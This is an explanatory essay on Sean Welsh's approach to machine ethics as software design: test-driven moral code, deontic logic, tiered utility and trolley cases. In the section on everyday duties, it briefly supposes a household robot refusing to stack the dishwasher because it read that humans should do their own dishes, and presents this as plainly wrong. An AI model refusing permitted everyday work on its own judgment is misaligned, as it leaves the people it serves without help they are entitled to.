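# Sean Welsh on machine ethics as a design problem and on formalizing moral rules

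## Why Welsh treats machine ethics as software design

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines choose morally right actions. It differs from robot ethics, which concerns the people who build and use robots. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, calls robot ethics "ethics for humans" and machine ethics "ethics for robots". Researchers in machine ethics have taken two main approaches. In top-down ethics, people write moral rules or principles and give them to the machine. In learned ethics, the machine acquires its moral classifications by being trained on examples or feedback.

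Sean Welsh, a software engineer who later took a doctorate in philosophy, writes the rules by hand and so belongs mostly to the top-down side. He regards moral competence in a robot as something to specify, design, code and test, much as a telephone company would commission a billing system. The publisher's biography for *Ethics and Security Automata* (2018), his book on robots that use force, lists a first degree in philosophy from the University of New South Wales and software work for British Telecommunications, Telstra, Fitch Ratings and James Cook University, among others. In Quillette's *Robot Ethics and Colonial Legacies with Sean Welsh* (2025), he said that he taught himself to program, fell into web development in 1995 and has earned his living by programming ever since. He was then working on payroll software for aged care and disability workers in Australia. The pay rules had so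 many conditions and clauses that he thought they were harder to understand than rocket flights to the moon. His research could also be described as turning a long written rulebook into code that gives the right answer for each case.

Welsh first brought that research to the public in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* (2015), an article against a proposed ban on autonomous weapons. The book followed, and then the doctoral thesis, *Exploratory moral code* (2019), at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Welsh also wrote a 2020 textbook, *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI*, with Bartneck, Lütge and Alan Wagner. In a warm 2018 review of *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, Welsh's one complaint is that Scharre is a little dismissive of AI's ability to make moral decisions.

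In *Exploratory moral code*, Welsh gives machine ethics two aims. The practical one is to put "moral competence" into the robots and other AI systems that engineers are building, and the other is to understand ethics better. He holds that ethics advances best when it resembles science as much as possible, and that building moral competence into social robots is a rigorous way to make it more scientific. The two aims call for different evidence, because a household robot succeeds if it behaves acceptably, whereas a moral theory has to be right, or at least better supported than its rivals.

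Welsh reads older moral theories as a programmer reads somebody else's code. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, judged actions by the happiness they produce, counting how long it lasts and how intense it is. In a podcast interview with Bartneck (2020), in *The Good Robot*, Welsh called this an attempt to solve ethics with "one line of code". He said critics have since found bugs in Bentham's data model, meaning the kinds of fact the theory takes into account. With Bartneck (2021), in *The Laws Of Robotics*, he called the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws "rather buggy". Under those laws a robot must not harm humans or let them come to harm, must obey orders and must preserve itself, in that order of priority. If a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a robot can switch it to a line with one person on it, the robot must either kill one or let five die. Both choices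 break the first law, and the laws give the robot no way to decide between them.

### One case at a time

The chapters of Welsh's 2018 book follow the stages of a commercial software project. The book covers concepts and method, then requirements (what the system must do) and solution design (how it will do it). Four chapters on development then cover specific norms, knowledge representation, cases about basic physical needs, and cases about fairness and autonomy. The chapters after that cover moral variation, testing, and production, the stage at which a firm puts its software to use.

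Within this sequence, Welsh works on one case at a time. He picks a concrete situation with an answer that most people accept and asks what information settles that problem "and that problem alone". He then writes code that reaches the answer from that information, and adds further cases. He explained the procedure to Bartneck using the trolley problem. To decide whether to throw the switch, the program needs little more than a value for human life and a value for the act of throwing a switch. With those values, five lives outweigh one.

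In the next case, a hospital surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. The numbers are the same as before, but the accepted answer is different, so the data model must lack something. Welsh suggests the missing factor is risk, since people on a trolley line may have accepted some danger, while the surgeon's victim had not. Innocence and fairness are hard to define for a computer, but a programmer can start with a smaller question, "Did the agent assume risk?", and store the answer as true or false.

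This pattern is test-driven development, which Kent Beck set out in a 2003 book and Welsh adopts by name in the thesis. The programmer first writes a test, which fails because the code to pass it does not exist yet. The programmer then writes just enough code to pass, tidies the result and adds another test. At every round, the code must still pass all the earlier tests.

A separate group has shown the cycle at work on a moral problem small enough to follow in full. Highstead, West and colleagues, in *Ethical Test Driven Development*, built a simulated agent in ACT-R, a framework for modelling human thought, and put it in charge of the trolley switch:

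- With no code at all, the agent did nothing, the trolley killed a person on the main line, and the first test failed.
- The team then made the agent throw the switch every time. It passed, until the next test put a person on the side line instead.
- Two conditional rules, one for each line, dealt with a single person on either.
- The last test put five people on the main line and one on the side line. To pass it the team had the agent compare the numbers and choose the line with fewer people.

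The final rule also covered all the earlier tests, so one principle had replaced several special instructions. Programmers call this step refactoring. It matters more in ethics than in most software because it may turn a list of verdicts into something like a theory.

Welsh also borrowed from psychometric AI, which Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed in 2003. It judges a system by its performance on tests, as psychologists judge human abilities. Applied to morals, this means measuring how many cases a machine gets right, without settling whether it really understands right and wrong. The publisher's description of *Ethics and Security Automata* says machines could show measurable levels of moral competence through "reasonable person" tests, based on the legal standard for conduct that no specific rule covers. In March 2020 Welsh told Bartneck that his design worked on "about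 70 test cases", which he described as the beginning of a long voyage. The figure is Welsh's own and covers only cases he had chosen, so it doesn't show how the code would perform on others.

### A closed world

Welsh keeps the problem manageable by limiting what the program has to find out. He works with weak AI, software that does particular tasks and has nothing like general human intelligence. He judged his own to be close to the level of common commercial software. He also makes a closed-world assumption, which means the program treats everything relevant to a decision as already stated and anything unstated as false. People read a railway timetable the same way. If it doesn't list a 3.15 to Leeds, they assume there isn't one.

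Someone gives the program a description, written in logic, of everything relevant to the case, which Welsh calls "all things represented". In a trolley case, the description states that the trolley cannot stop, the switch works, and five people are on one line and one is on the other. The program can then apply its rules, which Welsh writes in a logic of duties, and rank the possible actions when duties conflict. Welsh claims much less for the program in the open world, where it might encounter a trapeze and a spike instead of a switch and a railway line. In the 2021 conversation with Bartneck, he accepted that a robot outside the laboratory would need enough onboard cognition to handle unforeseen situations, because programmers cannot write them all down in advance.

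Bartneck objected that real robots seldom have a complete report. Welsh answered with the example of driverless cars. He said the rules of the road are settled and cause little moral argument, and that the cars fail at sensing. The two discussed a fatal accident involving an Uber test car, whose software, as Welsh understood it, kept reclassifying the object ahead. Welsh attributed this to faulty classification rather than doubt about any moral principle.

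This division of labour makes the method workable, since a programmer can test moral reasoning without first solving computer vision. But it leaves out uncertainty about what the car has detected, which matters morally. As Bartneck pointed out, a car that braked at every doubtful reading would never get anywhere, so Uber's engineers had built in a tolerance for uncertainty. Whoever sets that tolerance decides how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable for a smoother journey. A report that only marks statements as true or false omits the doubt, unless someone has already quantified it and decided how much weight it should carry. Welsh came close to conceding this later in the interview, when he agreed that telling a human from a balloon becomes a moral decision if the car is about to hit one or the other.

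Welsh readily accepts that a weak AI program bears no responsibility for what it does. He called it a puppet on a string and said the responsibility lay with him or the company that hired him. He said the same of any neural network he might train, because he would have chosen both the network and the data.

### The longitude comparison

Welsh has tried to judge how far this leaves machine ethics from a working product by comparing it to the search for a way to find longitude at sea. Navigators can work out their longitude, their position east or west of a fixed line, by comparing local noon with the time on that line. The Earth turns fifteen degrees an hour, so a difference of one hour means fifteen degrees of longitude. But navigators had no reliable way to know the reference time at sea. Spanish kings offered money for a solution, Galileo attempted one, and in the 1720s Jonathan Swift could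 still treat the search as a joke. By the 1760s there were two solutions, an accurate marine clock and an astronomical method, and James Cook was equipped to use both on his second voyage.

Welsh told Bartneck that machine ethics is roughly where the problem of finding longitude was in Swift's day, and that solving it would probably take 40 or 50 years and a huge research effort. He granted that ethics is harder. Longitude can be calculated from the difference between two times, while a moral case may depend on dozens of basic concepts, including interests, disgust, anger and fairness. Humans have much of this built in through pleasure and pain, but a programmer has to represent each piece explicitly.

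The parallel is good evidence that a problem can be solved after centuries of failure. It is a weak basis for predicting a date, because one success is little guide to how long a different problem will take. The forecast also dates from March 2020, before chatbots built on large language models came into general use. In 2025 Welsh told Quillette that a language model had passed the bar exam, so understanding the law was evidently not beyond AI. He thought robots still lagged because practical common sense is so hard to encode.

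### Who marks the tests

Longitude also differs from ethics in a way that matters for Welsh's method. A navigator with a bad clock eventually finds land in the wrong place, but nothing outside Welsh's exercise can show that he is wrong, because he chooses the cases, decides the right answer to each and writes the program that has to produce those answers. He has said frankly that the code he would write for a robot is "absolutely Sean Welsh's moral code". When the program passes, its answers match his verdicts, which may still be mistaken. A payroll programmer also writes down the expected wage and then the code to calculate it, but the pay rules exist independently of the programmer, and a court can settle what they mean.

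Consistency still has value, depending on how the code achieves it. A program with 70 separate instructions, one for each case, would pass every test, but we would learn nothing from it. Deriving all 70 answers from a few general concepts and one way of ranking actions, which is what Welsh aims to do, is harder and more informative. He claims only "tentative support" for the moral theory he draws from this work, a hybrid that weighs consequences, duties, and principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

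Even a compact program that passes its tests may rest on the wrong principle. In one variant of the trolley problem, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Highstead and colleagues note that their agent would fail this case, because it only counts deaths and would push him. To explain why people object, they cite the philosopher Philippa Foot, who distinguished between intending a death and merely foreseeing one. Welsh explains the same reaction by assumed risk. Programs built on either idea could pass both the switch test and the footbridge test, but they could differ if the one person on the side line were a picnicker who had accepted no risk. A program based on intention might still divert the trolley, because the death would be a side effect, while one based on assumed risk might not. A larger set of tests can also fail to distinguish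 between programs built on different principles.

Highstead and colleagues propose a partial remedy. In their scheme, philosophers write the tests and store them in a component called the Oracle, and the programmers see only the tests. The philosophers then examine the results for consequences that no test anticipated, and outsiders may inspect the Oracle. Programmers no longer mark their own work, which would expose some errors, though the verdicts would still be the opinions of whoever wrote them. Checking the code on new cases requires something more, such as cases that the programmers don't see until the code is finished.

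Welsh replies that he is not yet trying to certify a product. He told Bartneck that the thrust of his work is "to use AI to clarify the human debate", so that people can agree on a requirements specification for a moral robot before anyone designs and ships one. On this account, the code is a prototype that helps to find out what the requirements are. Human verdicts belong in the tests because a specification records what people want. Disagreement is also useful, because someone who rejects the answer in the hospital case has to say which fact the program has left out or weighed wrongly. Nor does the robot need to prove its own axioms, the starting assumptions of its logic. Welsh told Bartneck in 2021 that humans can sign them off as fit for purpose for a particular robot.

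That answers the charge of circularity to the extent that people really agree. Psychologists try out a test on large samples before relying on its scores, whereas in these interviews Welsh appeals to what more or less everybody would say. The appeal is probably safe for his example of a robot that empties a patient's bedpan, but somebody would have to ask people about the cases on fairness and autonomy in the later chapters of his book.

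## From a moral or legal rule to a robot's decision

### Law first

Before a programmer can write a moral rule, somebody has to decide whose morality it will express. Welsh avoids most of that argument by starting with local law. When Bartneck asked him in 2020 which ethical theory a robot should follow, he said a robot bound for Christchurch should do whatever would stand up in the magistrates' court at Timaru, a town down the coast. He said the laws against murder, rape, kidnapping and arson would supply perhaps "a third or a quarter" of its ethics without controversy. He gave Quillette much the same answer in 2025 when asked about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. He said philosophers have always argued about values, whereas the law has the advantage of being "predefined".

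Some legal rules are easy to code. In a 2021 conversation, Bartneck asked Welsh what a robot should do if Bartneck ordered an alcoholic drink and his partner told it to refuse. Welsh suggested a rule against serving anyone who is a minor, intoxicated or disorderly. If the robot can tell whether the customer is any of these, the rule may settle whom it should obey.

Most law does not work this way, because statutes leave gaps. Courts fill many of them with the reasonable person standard, which asks what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. Welsh traces the standard to the good *pater familias*, the responsible head of a household in Roman law. In 2020 he compared it to the filler a decorator pushes into cracks, estimated that it makes up "about nine tenths of the law", and thought it would be "extraordinarily difficult" to reproduce in AI. These are spoken guesses, but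 they suggest that the law settles many arguments about what a robot should do and still leaves the programmer most of the work of getting a robot to do it.

The law also omits duties that most people recognise. In most common-law countries a passer-by has no general legal duty to rescue a stranger, so a robot that did nothing beyond obeying the law could walk past a drowning child. Welsh expects people to think badly of a robot that did this.

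### Turning a situation into symbols

Welsh's co-written textbook, *An Introduction To Ethics In Robotics And AI* (2020), works through such a case. A robot is walking to the post office with a letter when a toddler chasing a duck slips and falls into a stream one metre deep. The robot is waterproof. A human sees at once what to do, but the robot has no empathy and no sense of emergency, so it has to derive the answer.

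It first needs symbols to reason with. Converting raw sensor data into symbols for objects, their properties and the relations between them is called symbol grounding, and the textbook assumes that this step has succeeded. In the thesis, Welsh holds that moral reasoning then needs at least three kinds of representation:

- Classification records what things are, such as a toddler or a letter.
- Causation records what leads to what.
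- Evaluation records which outcomes are good or bad.

Welsh represents causation with directed acyclic graphs, which he takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a graph consists of points joined by arrows, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, so no event can be among its own causes. He represents classification and evaluation in a similar way, then converts the graphs into logical and mathematical statements that a computer can process.

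As an illustration that is not Welsh's own, a simplified graph for the toddler case could start at "robot enters the water". One arrow leads to "toddler gets out" and then to "toddler lives". Another leads to "robot reaches the post office late" and then to "letter arrives a day late". The evaluation marks "toddler lives" as very good and "letter arrives a day late" as slightly bad. To compare the robot's options, the program sets the starting point to true or false and follows the arrows. If it is false, the robot stays on the path, the letter arrives on time and the toddler drowns.

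A critic can point to a missing arrow in a graph like this, but would find it harder to identify what an intuition leaves out. Drawing the graph also forces the programmer to choose how far ahead to look. Bartneck asked Welsh whether a robot should stop him from eating fast food, and Welsh replied that one greasy burger does little harm, but one every night for ten or twenty years might damage the heart. A graph that stops at tonight's dinner would omit that risk. Eating a burger tonight also makes eating one tomorrow more likely, and an acyclic graph can represent this habit only with a separate point for each day.

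### Duties as ordinary statements

The graph predicts what will happen, but the robot still needs duties that require it to act. Welsh writes them as reactive duties, meaning that features of the situation trigger them. The textbook gives a simple rule for a robot that polices traffic. If a driver is speeding, the robot is obligated to issue that driver a ticket. This rule needs only two inputs, a symbol for the vehicle and another for whether it was speeding.

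Welsh compares reactive duties to the "prima facie duties" of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In a 1930 book, Ross argued that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs they have done and not injuring others. Each duty is binding unless it conflicts with a weightier one. Someone who misses an appointment to help at a road accident acts rightly, but the promise still matters, and the person left waiting may deserve an apology. Ross thought that no general ranking of these duties was possible and that people must judge each case individually. Welsh also treats duties as overridable, but he uses a calculation instead of judgement to decide which one prevails.

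Welsh expresses the duties in deontic predicate logic (DPL) because of how the usual notation handles conflicting obligations. Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, puts a modal operator in front of a whole sentence, so that O(p) means "it is obligatory that p". Under one of its axioms, if O(p) holds, then O(not-p) does not, so obligations can never contradict each other.

In the toddler case, the robot has the duties O(rescue the toddler) and O(post the letter on time). Suppose the system also treats it as a fixed truth that if the robot rescues the toddler, it will not post the letter on time. O(not post the letter on time) then follows from the duty to rescue. Under the axiom, this contradicts the duty to post the letter on time, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including a duty to throw the letter into the stream.

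DPL has no such operator. Welsh classes it as a "non-modal deontic logic", a term he takes from the computer scientist Robert Kowalski. In a non-modal logic, obligation can be an ordinary relation between an agent and an action, much as "is taller than" is a relation between two people. The traffic rule and a rescue rule might then look like this, in an illustrative notation that is not Welsh's:

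- Speeding(x) → Obligated(robot, ticket(x))
- Drowning(y) → Obligated(robot, rescue(y))

Obligated(robot, rescue(toddler)) and Obligated(robot, post(letter)) can now both be true, because no axiom rules out the combination. The program can record the clash and pass it on. But the programmer has to supply connections that the standard logic provides automatically, such as the rule that an act is forbidden whenever the robot is obligated to refrain from it.

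Welsh told Bartneck in 2021 that reactive rules are useful because they reduce computation. The traffic robot does not have to estimate the effects of every ticket, and it deliberates only when duties conflict. But duties can conflict only if the program contains them. A postal robot with no rule about people in water has only one duty, so it detects no conflict and walks on. Reactive rules therefore work best where the programmer has anticipated everything that could interrupt the task.

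### Ranking the actions

When duties conflict, the program compares the actions using a relation written ≻ and read as "is better than". Welsh places this relation outside the logic. DPL derives the duties, and a separate calculation ranks the actions using a moral ontology, an organised list of the interests that matter morally. The highest-ranked action is the robot's duty all things considered.

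The simplest calculation would give every outcome a number and add up the numbers. *An Introduction To Ethics In Robotics And AI* shows how this fails. Suppose the toddler's life is worth 1,000,000 and a letter delivered on time is worth 1. A robot with one letter stops to help, but a robot driving a truck with 1,000,001 letters does not, because the letters are worth one point more than the child's life. Raising the value of a life to a billion only increases the number of letters needed to outweigh it.

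Welsh's answer is lexical priority, a name that comes from the way a dictionary orders words. The second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, used the idea to put basic liberties ahead of economic advantages. Welsh combines it with moral force, a simple and approximate measure of how much good or harm is at stake, and calls the result tiered utility. The thesis names six tiers in this order:

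1. fairness
2. autonomy
3. basic physical needs
4. basic social needs
5. exploration
6. wants

In the abstract, Welsh links lexical priority to these tiers but does not say outright that the list runs from highest to lowest. That is the natural reading, and it fits some of his other views. In 2021 he said that the safety of life must rank above the safety of property. Ranking autonomy above physical needs would also explain why a surgeon may not take one person's organs to save five.

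Another remark from the same conversation is hard to reconcile with this ranking. Welsh told Bartneck that people who objected to pandemic lockdowns valued their freedom highly, but that this meant letting grandparents die, which he found "a bit monstrous". If autonomy always outranked physical needs, the objectors would have had a strong case. Welsh could say that autonomy in his list means something narrower than freedom of movement, or that exposing old people to infection is unfair to them. Either way, the names of the tiers would be of little help in deciding cases until someone defined them.

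The following example, again not Welsh's own, needs only the order of the lower tiers. A robot on a hospital ward has time for one errand. Five visitors want tea, and each want has a force of 3. One patient needs a drink and cannot reach the water jug. This is a basic physical need with a force of 4.

| Action | Basic physical needs | Wants | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch tea for five visitors | 0 | 15 | 15 |
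| Give the patient water | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A plain sum favours the visitors by 15 to 4. Under lexical priority, the program starts at the top tier and moves down until it finds a tier in which the actions differ. The two actions tie on fairness and autonomy. On basic physical needs, the patient's drink leads by 4 to 0, so the program stops there without counting the wants. Five hundred visitors would not change the result. Their wants would count if the robot could choose between two equally quick ways of bringing the water, one of which passed the tea urn.

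A ranking of this kind is never circular. Parfit (2017), writing in a different context, notes in *Responses* that X cannot be better than Y all things considered while Y is also better than X. Two actions can still tie, and Parfit allows several options to count as "best" if none of them is worse than the rest. A robot needs further instructions for ties. Welsh's example is a self-driving car whose two passengers give opposite directions. He said that the car could not resolve the conflict without more information, though its designers might tell it to do nothing or to call for help.

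### Triple theory ++

The tiers and the ranking belong to a moral theory Welsh calls triple theory ++, after the programming operator that adds one to a number. It starts from the Triple Theory of Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who tried to reconcile three rival traditions. Roughly, Parfit held that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle whose general acceptance would make things go best, that everyone could rationally will as a universal law, and that nobody could reasonably reject.

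Welsh takes something from each tradition:

- Moral force comes from Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, and resembles the utility that utilitarians add up.
- Immanuel Kant supplies the test of universal law and the ban on treating people merely as a means.
- The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon contributes reasonable rejection and the idea that moral agents must have a proper motivation. Welsh fills out the second idea from psychology, including Abraham Maslow's work on human needs.

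The additions come from Rawls, and Welsh says they make reasonable rejection more detailed and easier for a machine to apply. Besides lexical priority, he adds a local veil of ignorance and a floor constraint. The New York Review of Books describes people behind Rawls's veil as choosing principles without knowing "particular facts that would bias their judgments". The word "local" suggests that Welsh applies the veil to the people involved in one case, whereas Rawls applied it to a whole society. In debates about distributive justice, a floor constraint guarantees everyone a minimum, and the rest is distributed according to another principle.

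Parfit compared the three theories to climbers who reach the same summit by different routes, and he took their agreement as a sign that they were right. McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit’s ‘Triple Theory’ and its Troubles*, doubt both that the theories agree and that their agreement would be good evidence. The more Parfit alters the theories, they argue, the less their agreement proves, since "of course they agree if they’ve been modified to do so". Welsh is less exposed to this objection, because a designer can borrow parts that work without showing that their inventors would have agreed. But he needs a rule for cases where the parts conflict, such as when moral force favours using one person to save many and Kant's ban forbids it. One way to settle that case would be to place the ban in a high tier.

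McNaughton and Rawling prefer a view much closer to Ross's. They hold that an ethical theory needs only reasons, the strengths of those reasons, and an account of what an agent could reasonably be expected to know. They illustrate the last requirement with a doctor who has three pills for a moderately ill patient. One pill would cure him, another would kill him, and she cannot find out which is which. The third would give partial relief. She ought to prescribe the third, although she knows it isn't the best. A ranking of actual outcomes would put the cure first, so a robot in her position needs a ranking that takes account of probabilities.

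### The trouble with strict priority

The main weakness of lexical priority is that the smallest gain in a high tier takes precedence over any loss in the tiers below it, and probabilities make this worse. Suppose a robot manages the queue at a clinic, and fairness means serving people in order of arrival. If fairness is in the top tier, the robot would keep to that order even if someone at the back stopped breathing. Welsh could answer that a fair queue lets emergencies go first. That seems right, but it makes physical needs part of the definition of fairness, so the tiers are no longer separate. Rawls conceded that a lexical order cannot in general be strictly correct, and defended it as an approximation under certain conditions.

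Once probabilities are included, the lower tiers might never affect the decision. Every trip with hot tea carries a tiny chance of scalding a person, which is a matter of basic physical needs. No number of thirsty visitors could outweigh that chance, so a robot that applied strict priority literally would never fetch the tea. Because moral force is only approximate, a programmer could round very small chances down to zero. The actions would then be equal on physical needs, and the robot would choose between them based on wants. This rounding is a moral choice, much like the tolerance for uncertainty in Uber's test car. If each trip carried a risk just below a cut-off of one in a million, every robot would treat the risk as zero, but a fleet making ten million trips a day would scald nearly ten people daily.

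The floor constraint may remove the worst results. If it guarantees everyone a minimum of physical safety and applies before the tiers do, a small gain in fairness cannot justify leaving a patient to suffocate. The floor would then in effect add a seventh tier to the original six, above fairness. The old difficulty would also return in a smaller form, because a slight shortfall below the minimum for one person would outweigh very large losses for people who remained above it.

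Reasonable rejection offers another solution, since the person at the back of the queue could surely reject a principle that let them die to preserve the order of arrival. A machine can use this solution only if someone can compute which rejections are reasonable. Welsh introduced lexical priority partly to make reasonable rejection definite enough to program, so he would need an independent account of what is reasonable before he could use reasonable rejection to correct lexical priority.

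A third possibility is to replace strict priority with heavy weights. If each point of physical need counted for a thousand points of want, the patient's drink would score 4,000 and outweigh the five cups of tea. It would take 1,334 visitors, with a combined score of 4,002, to reverse the decision. This avoids the paralysis over tiny risks, but it brings back the problem of the truckload of letters. On any fixed list of test cases, large enough weights would give the same answers as strict priority.

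### What a robot has time to compute

Even with a ranking free of these faults, the robot would have to decide before the toddler drowned. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) studies morality from this computational side, asking how to give machines the capacity for moral reasoning and action. He proposes a framework that draws on virtue ethics, the tradition that starts from good character. Welsh's combination of logic and ranking also has limits.

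Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that, for predicate logic in general, no procedure can always determine whether a statement follows from a set of premises. A program searching for a proof that doesn't exist may search forever. Welsh's closed world can avoid this if it contains a fixed, finite list of objects, because the program then has only finitely many statements to check.

Even a finite set of plans can be too large to search. A plan with 20 yes-or-no choices has 1,048,576 versions, and one with 30 has more than a billion. Comparing two finished plans takes at most six steps, one for each tier, but finding the plans and predicting what each would cause takes more computation. Reactive duties help by directing the search to a few actions that matter, such as entering the water or continuing to the post office.

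Welsh also limits what the robot has to consider. He told Bartneck that getting robots to choose well about things within their "circle of perception", where the consequences come soon, is a big enough project. He had been discussing Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who argues that anyone who must save a child from a pond must also give money to save children far away. Welsh thinks this demands too much. He pointed out that nobody would want to pay for a household robot that left the washing, went to Africa to rescue children and charged its owner's card for the trip. He also holds that duties depend on moral relationships, and that his mother, for example, has no such relationship with children in Latin America. Singer denies that distance affects the duty, so anyone who designs a robot to consider only what is nearby is siding with Welsh.

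## Everyday duties before trolley problems

Welsh thinks machine ethics has neglected uncontroversial everyday duties, such as a household robot's duty to do the washing. In the 2020 interview, Bartneck remarked that people who discuss robots and ethics think of Asimov and great moral dilemmas and pay little attention to day-to-day activities. Welsh called this "a huge mistake" and said his interest in the everyday set his work apart. He uses trolley problems and other classic problems of moral philosophy as test cases, but complains that the attention to dilemmas makes people seem to disagree about morality far more than they do. He argues that robots have to learn the "morally obvious" before they attempt anything contentious.

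### The morally obvious

Welsh tests whether an everyday act is morally right by imagining the opposite. Suppose an owner asks a robot to stack the dishwasher after dinner, and it refuses because it has read on Google that humans ought to do their own dishes. Most people would say the robot had done wrong, so stacking the dishes was the right thing to do, even if nobody would normally call it that. Welsh applied the same test to his own day. He had arrived at 2.30 as promised, and he had parked in a proper space and not in the middle of the road.

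Obvious duties still take work to code. A robot should empty the bedpan of a sick man who can't get to the toilet, but Welsh wants the program to represent why. The program must specify who acts, who is affected, what the action is, and which of the possible results are good or bad. It must include even the unpleasantness of lying beside a full bedpan, which is obvious to any human carer.

Welsh draws part of his evidence that most morality is undisputed from politics. He once worked for an Australian politician in Canberra and wrote daily press releases attacking the other side. Reporters concentrate on question time, the hour when ministers face hostile questions, and anyone who watched only that would think parliament did nothing but fight. Welsh estimates that 80% of government bills pass without argument. Party managers might allow two minutes of debate on a bill to reform the drains.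 He thinks storytellers distort morality in the same way, because a story needs a conflict.

The comparison supports his claim about how common agreement is, but counting decisions doesn't show how much depends on each one. A parliament could pass four drainage bills without objection and then divide bitterly over a fifth bill that takes the country to war. Bartneck similarly argued that driverless cars attract attention because they can kill people, while a robot that fails to fill the dishwasher does little damage.

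Welsh proposes that a household robot should decline to answer contested questions. He imagines a pregnant girl, not quite sixteen, who asks the robot whether she should have an abortion. It should behave like Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, by saying it regrets that it cannot help and telling her to talk to her mother. This makes commercial sense, since few families would buy a robot that gave their daughter its own view. But a robot that declines the question still has to choose whom to send her to, and that is also a moral decision. The girl may be afraid of her mother, and some people would send her to a doctor who would keep the conversation private.

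### Three cases with the same numbers

Welsh uses three dilemmas, the switch, the surgeon and the footbridge, to examine why people accept some sacrifices and not others. In each, one death would prevent five. Most people would throw the switch as a bystander, but would not kill a healthy person for the organs or push the large man off the bridge. Welsh explains the difference by assumed risk, together with innocence and fairness. The healthy person and the man on the bridge had no part in the emergency until somebody dragged them into it, so it would be unfair to use them.

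Other philosophers explain the same reactions differently. Philippa Foot, who devised the original trolley case, came to rely on the difference between a negative duty not to kill and a weaker positive duty to give aid. Her first case had a driver instead of a bystander. The driver will kill somebody whichever way the trolley goes, and killing one is better than killing five, whereas the surgeon must choose between killing one and letting five die. Frances Kamm's explanation depends on how the death is connected to the rescue. When the trolley is turned, the one person's death results from the same event that saves the five, whereas on the footbridge the death is the means of saving them.

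Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, looks to law for the answer. Following Kant, she separates duties of right, which a public authority may enforce, from duties of virtue, which people may reasonably dispute in particular cases. The law protects the large man from being killed to help others, and this protection takes priority over saving the five, which is only an ethical duty. Foot's driver faces a conflict between legal duties instead, because the law requires anyone in charge of a vehicle to drive it safely, and the driver owes this duty to all six people on the tracks. In that case, Wright thinks it rational to fall back on violating as few rights as possible.

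The table applies each explanation to the three cases. The bystander entries for Foot and Wright are inferences, since both explanations were developed for the driver's case.

| What matters | Switch, with a bystander | Surgeon | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deaths | Throw it | Operate | Push |
| Assumed risk (Welsh) | Throw it | Refuse | Refuse |
| Killing or letting die (Foot) | Probably leave it | Refuse | Refuse |
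| Death as a means (Kamm) | Throw it | Refuse | Refuse |
| Legal rights first (Wright) | Probably leave it | Refuse | Refuse |

The third and fifth rows differ from the common verdict because a bystander has no duty to drive safely and would kill the one person by acting. Wright considers the bystander version a bad thought experiment because people's answers change with its wording and the order in which they hear the cases. She suspects they disagree about whether someone holding a switch is enough like a driver.

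A case from Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) is a problem for Welsh's own explanation. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a driverless car brakes, the crowd will die. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, only he will die. Keeling thinks the car may brake, since a duty to kill the rider would be too demanding. But motorcyclists accept the dangers of the road, while people on a pavement accept very few, so assumed risk and the number of deaths both favour hitting the rider. Welsh could reply that the rider accepted the risk of an accident but never agreed to let a car run him down on purpose. However, the same reply applies to the one person on the side line, who never agreed to let somebody deliberately turn a trolley towards them.

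### Tests of machines and tests of theories

Welsh counts the trolley cases among the tests his code has to pass. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that engineers should not use dilemmas as benchmarks for whether a machine behaves ethically. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it. The best-known source of data on dilemmas is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that collected nearly 40 million responses about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Three of the experiment's researchers, working with others, later proposed that machines could settle such cases by a kind of vote based on people's choices.

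A car that scored well on this benchmark would tend to agree with the average player. LaCroix objects that engineers would then call the car ethical, although the score measures opinion. He also thinks they misunderstand the purpose of dilemmas. Philosophers design dilemmas to have no right answer. They vary the details until people's reactions change, then try to work out which detail made the difference. At most, they can conclude that if people have certain intuitions, a particular feature of the case explains them.

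This criticism applies to only part of Welsh's practice. He uses dilemmas as LaCroix recommends when he compares the switch case with the surgeon case and looks for the missing fact, but he is closer to the practice LaCroix condemns when he records a verdict on the switch case and counts a match as a pass. Welsh could reply that the individual cases are hardly dilemmas, since Wright cites surveys in which about 90% of people would turn the trolley as its driver and about 90% would not push the man. LaCroix would answer that this is still a fact about people. But LaCroix's argument gives Welsh a good reason to put everyday duties first, because a test needs a right answer and the bedpan case has one.

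Everyday duties, by contrast, can't show which moral theory a program contains, because utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists would all empty the bedpan. Choosing between theories requires a case where they disagree, and Keeling defends using trolley problems for this purpose. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. In the same way, a trolley case can show that killing differs morally from letting die, even if no car ever has to choose between one person and five.

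Welsh has two aims for machine ethics: bedpan cases suit the aim of building competent robots, and trolley cases suit the aim of improving moral theory. Keeling himself warns against programming a car with answers to trolley cases, because doing so assumes the car knows exactly who is in danger and what each manoeuvre will do. He wants engineers and philosophers to use the cases to decide what matters, then design the car accordingly. A verdict about trolleys also may not apply to cars. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, uses the methods of the trolley literature to argue that a car should not swerve if this would endanger other people, even if the bystander in the trolley problem ought to throw the switch.

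### Why a driverless car cannot decline the question

Welsh regards driving as mainly a sensing problem. He said that "essentially all" of a driverless car's ethics was to avoid collisions and get from A to B. He and Bartneck discussed the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, which killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle in the street. LaCroix reports that the car's software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object.

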